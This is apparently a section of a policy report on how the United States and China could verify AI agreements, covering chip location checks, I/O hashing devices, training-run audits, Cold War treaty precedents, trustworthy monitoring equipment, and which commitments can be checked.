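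Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

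Engineers have built a basic version of this chip-tracking method for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The U.S. semiconductor industry association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The method can't locate chips in storage, and it fails if someone steals a chip's key or tampers with the servers or the network.

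The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have safeguards against smuggling within a year of the bill becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location checks, and that owners could prepare for inspections they expected. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was required agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three that Congress was considering attaching in November.

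China is unlikely to trust a reporting function that Americans put in its chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Chips could also certify which programs they run, using security features that some already have. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually provide the most detailed evidence, but warn of unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Harack and colleagues add that a new function would take years to reach enough chips.

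A device outside the chip is easier to add and to examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for one on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data that pass through, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal them. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a secure facility that checks them against the rules. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

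The device would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden computation out through the cables unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent the computation itself. Guards or cameras would also have to ensure that nobody carried the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Nobody had built one when they published the design in June 2026.

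### Proofs about a training run

To support a claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, a developer could save copies of the model during training and give inspectors a hash of each. The inspectors would choose a stretch of the training at random, rerun it from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matched the hash of the next copy. A match would be good evidence that the developer had described that stretch honestly.

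A rerun requires the model, its data and its code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore conduct reruns in a data centre that both countries trust to release only the result. No such data centre exists, and if its security failed, the inspecting country could take the whole model. Reruns also don't always match the original exactly, so inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheater might exploit.

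Even a perfect account of one training run doesn't rule out another. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners account for all of their chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and at 40% of full speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how the owner used 95% of the time, a hidden run of that size would take more than 19 months using the remaining 360,000 chip-hours a month. But ten such data centres could combine their unaccounted-for hours and finish one in two months, so the accounts have to cover all of a country's large sites.

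A cruder method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data that ordinary training requires. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The method may become less reliable as developers learn to train over slower links. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time writing answers in both.

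Most of these technical methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart reviewed them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues also expected that a government could get around the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues were more hopeful and thought a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. Detailed designs like the one by Cankaya and colleagues are progress, but none has been tested against a real intelligence agency.

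### Measuring only what the agreement needs

Cold War negotiators limited the exposure of secrets by agreeing on exactly what inspectors would measure. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the treaty was still unratified in 1988. That year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other measured it.

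The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The scientists worked out how powerful the explosion was from how fast the cable shortened, without having to see inside the bomb. The experiment helped the two countries agree on detailed rules for such measurements, and they ratified the treaty in 1990.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 limited ordinary cameras on inspection flights to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's equipment. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the inspected country could check the aircraft before the flight to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft. These precautions protected secrets, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021 as relations worsened.

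An AI agreement could use similar limits. A meter that recorded a data centre's electricity use every second might reveal what kind of work it was doing, while a monthly total would reveal little beyond its size. But a monthly total could also hide a forbidden training run among permitted work. The nuclear negotiators had an easier problem, because their treaty directly limited the power of an explosion. Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability.

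### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Verification research gives away relatively little about AI itself, but the tools it produces could be dangerous. Whoever writes the software or makes the chips for a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it. The inspected country could use the flaw to make a forbidden training run look legal, while the inspecting country could use it to send home the secrets the device was supposed to protect. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey finding that no single method can rule out hidden changes to a chip by a highly capable adversary. Engineers can't repair a flaw in the chip itself with a software update.

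The design tries to avoid the problem by not requiring either country to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a simple part that divides a beam of light, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspector receives. The owner can then confirm that only the correct hashes leave the building. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message.

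Developing the monitoring equipment openly makes flaws harder to hide. If its designs and code are public, experts from both countries and elsewhere can search them for flaws, and the two governments can pay rewards for any that people find. Harack and colleagues also suggest making the equipment together in older factories, since it doesn't need the most advanced chips. Each side could then pick finished devices at random and take them apart. The questions in a safety test can stay secret, because only the equipment has to be public.

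Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look in time. In 2024, a contributor of more than two years hid a backdoor in XZ, a widely used open-source program. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. Two rival governments would probably examine their monitoring equipment more carefully than volunteers examined XZ, but each would also have more skilled people trying to fool the other.

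### Which commitments can be checked?

The table ranks commitments that governments or experts have discussed, starting with the easiest to check.

| Commitment | What the other country could check | How well it could do so in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Whether the line works, and whether a warning matches its own records | Fairly well for warnings it receives, but not for incidents the sender hides |
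| Test models before release | The abilities of any published model, by testing it again | Well for open-weight models, poorly for closed or unreleased ones |
| Limit large training runs | The number and location of most large data centres | Poorly, because it can't confirm what the chips compute |
| Limit research on better algorithms | Publications, hiring and reports from staff | Very poorly |
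| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Published rules, exercises and purchases | Hardly at all |

Incident warnings come first because the receiver can check them without entering the sender's laboratories. A withheld warning is much harder to detect, but a country that sends warnings and receives none loses little.

Americans can easily check test results for a Chinese open-weight model by downloading it and repeating the tests, although this shows only what the model can do, not whether its developer tested it before release. Chinese officials can't do the same with a closed American model. They would need an auditor they trusted, or a secure facility that could also confirm that the model tested was the one on sale.

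Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training because experiments can be small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the algorithmic improvements in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group of eight chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including code reviews and resident auditors, and guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. A ban might slow a company that obeys the law, but it would not reassure anyone worried about a secret government laboratory.

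The pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions is the hardest to check. Nine days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. To be certain that humans were still involved, inspectors would have to examine the weapons and command systems themselves, probably during a war, which no army would allow. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they studied, and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious work.

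Each country could still collect some evidence from outside. Chinese procurement notices describe the systems the PLA wants, and American military rules are partly public. If a drone in an exercise kept choosing targets after losing contact with its operators, observers could conclude that it can act without them. But none of this would show what either military would do in a real crisis.

The two militaries could also use hashes to settle disputes after an attack. Each would record who approved an attack and immediately send the other a hash of the record. The hash would reveal nothing about the record's contents. If a drone later sank a ship, the military that launched it could disclose that one record, and the hash would prove that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was accurate to begin with or that the officer had time to consider the attack before approving it.
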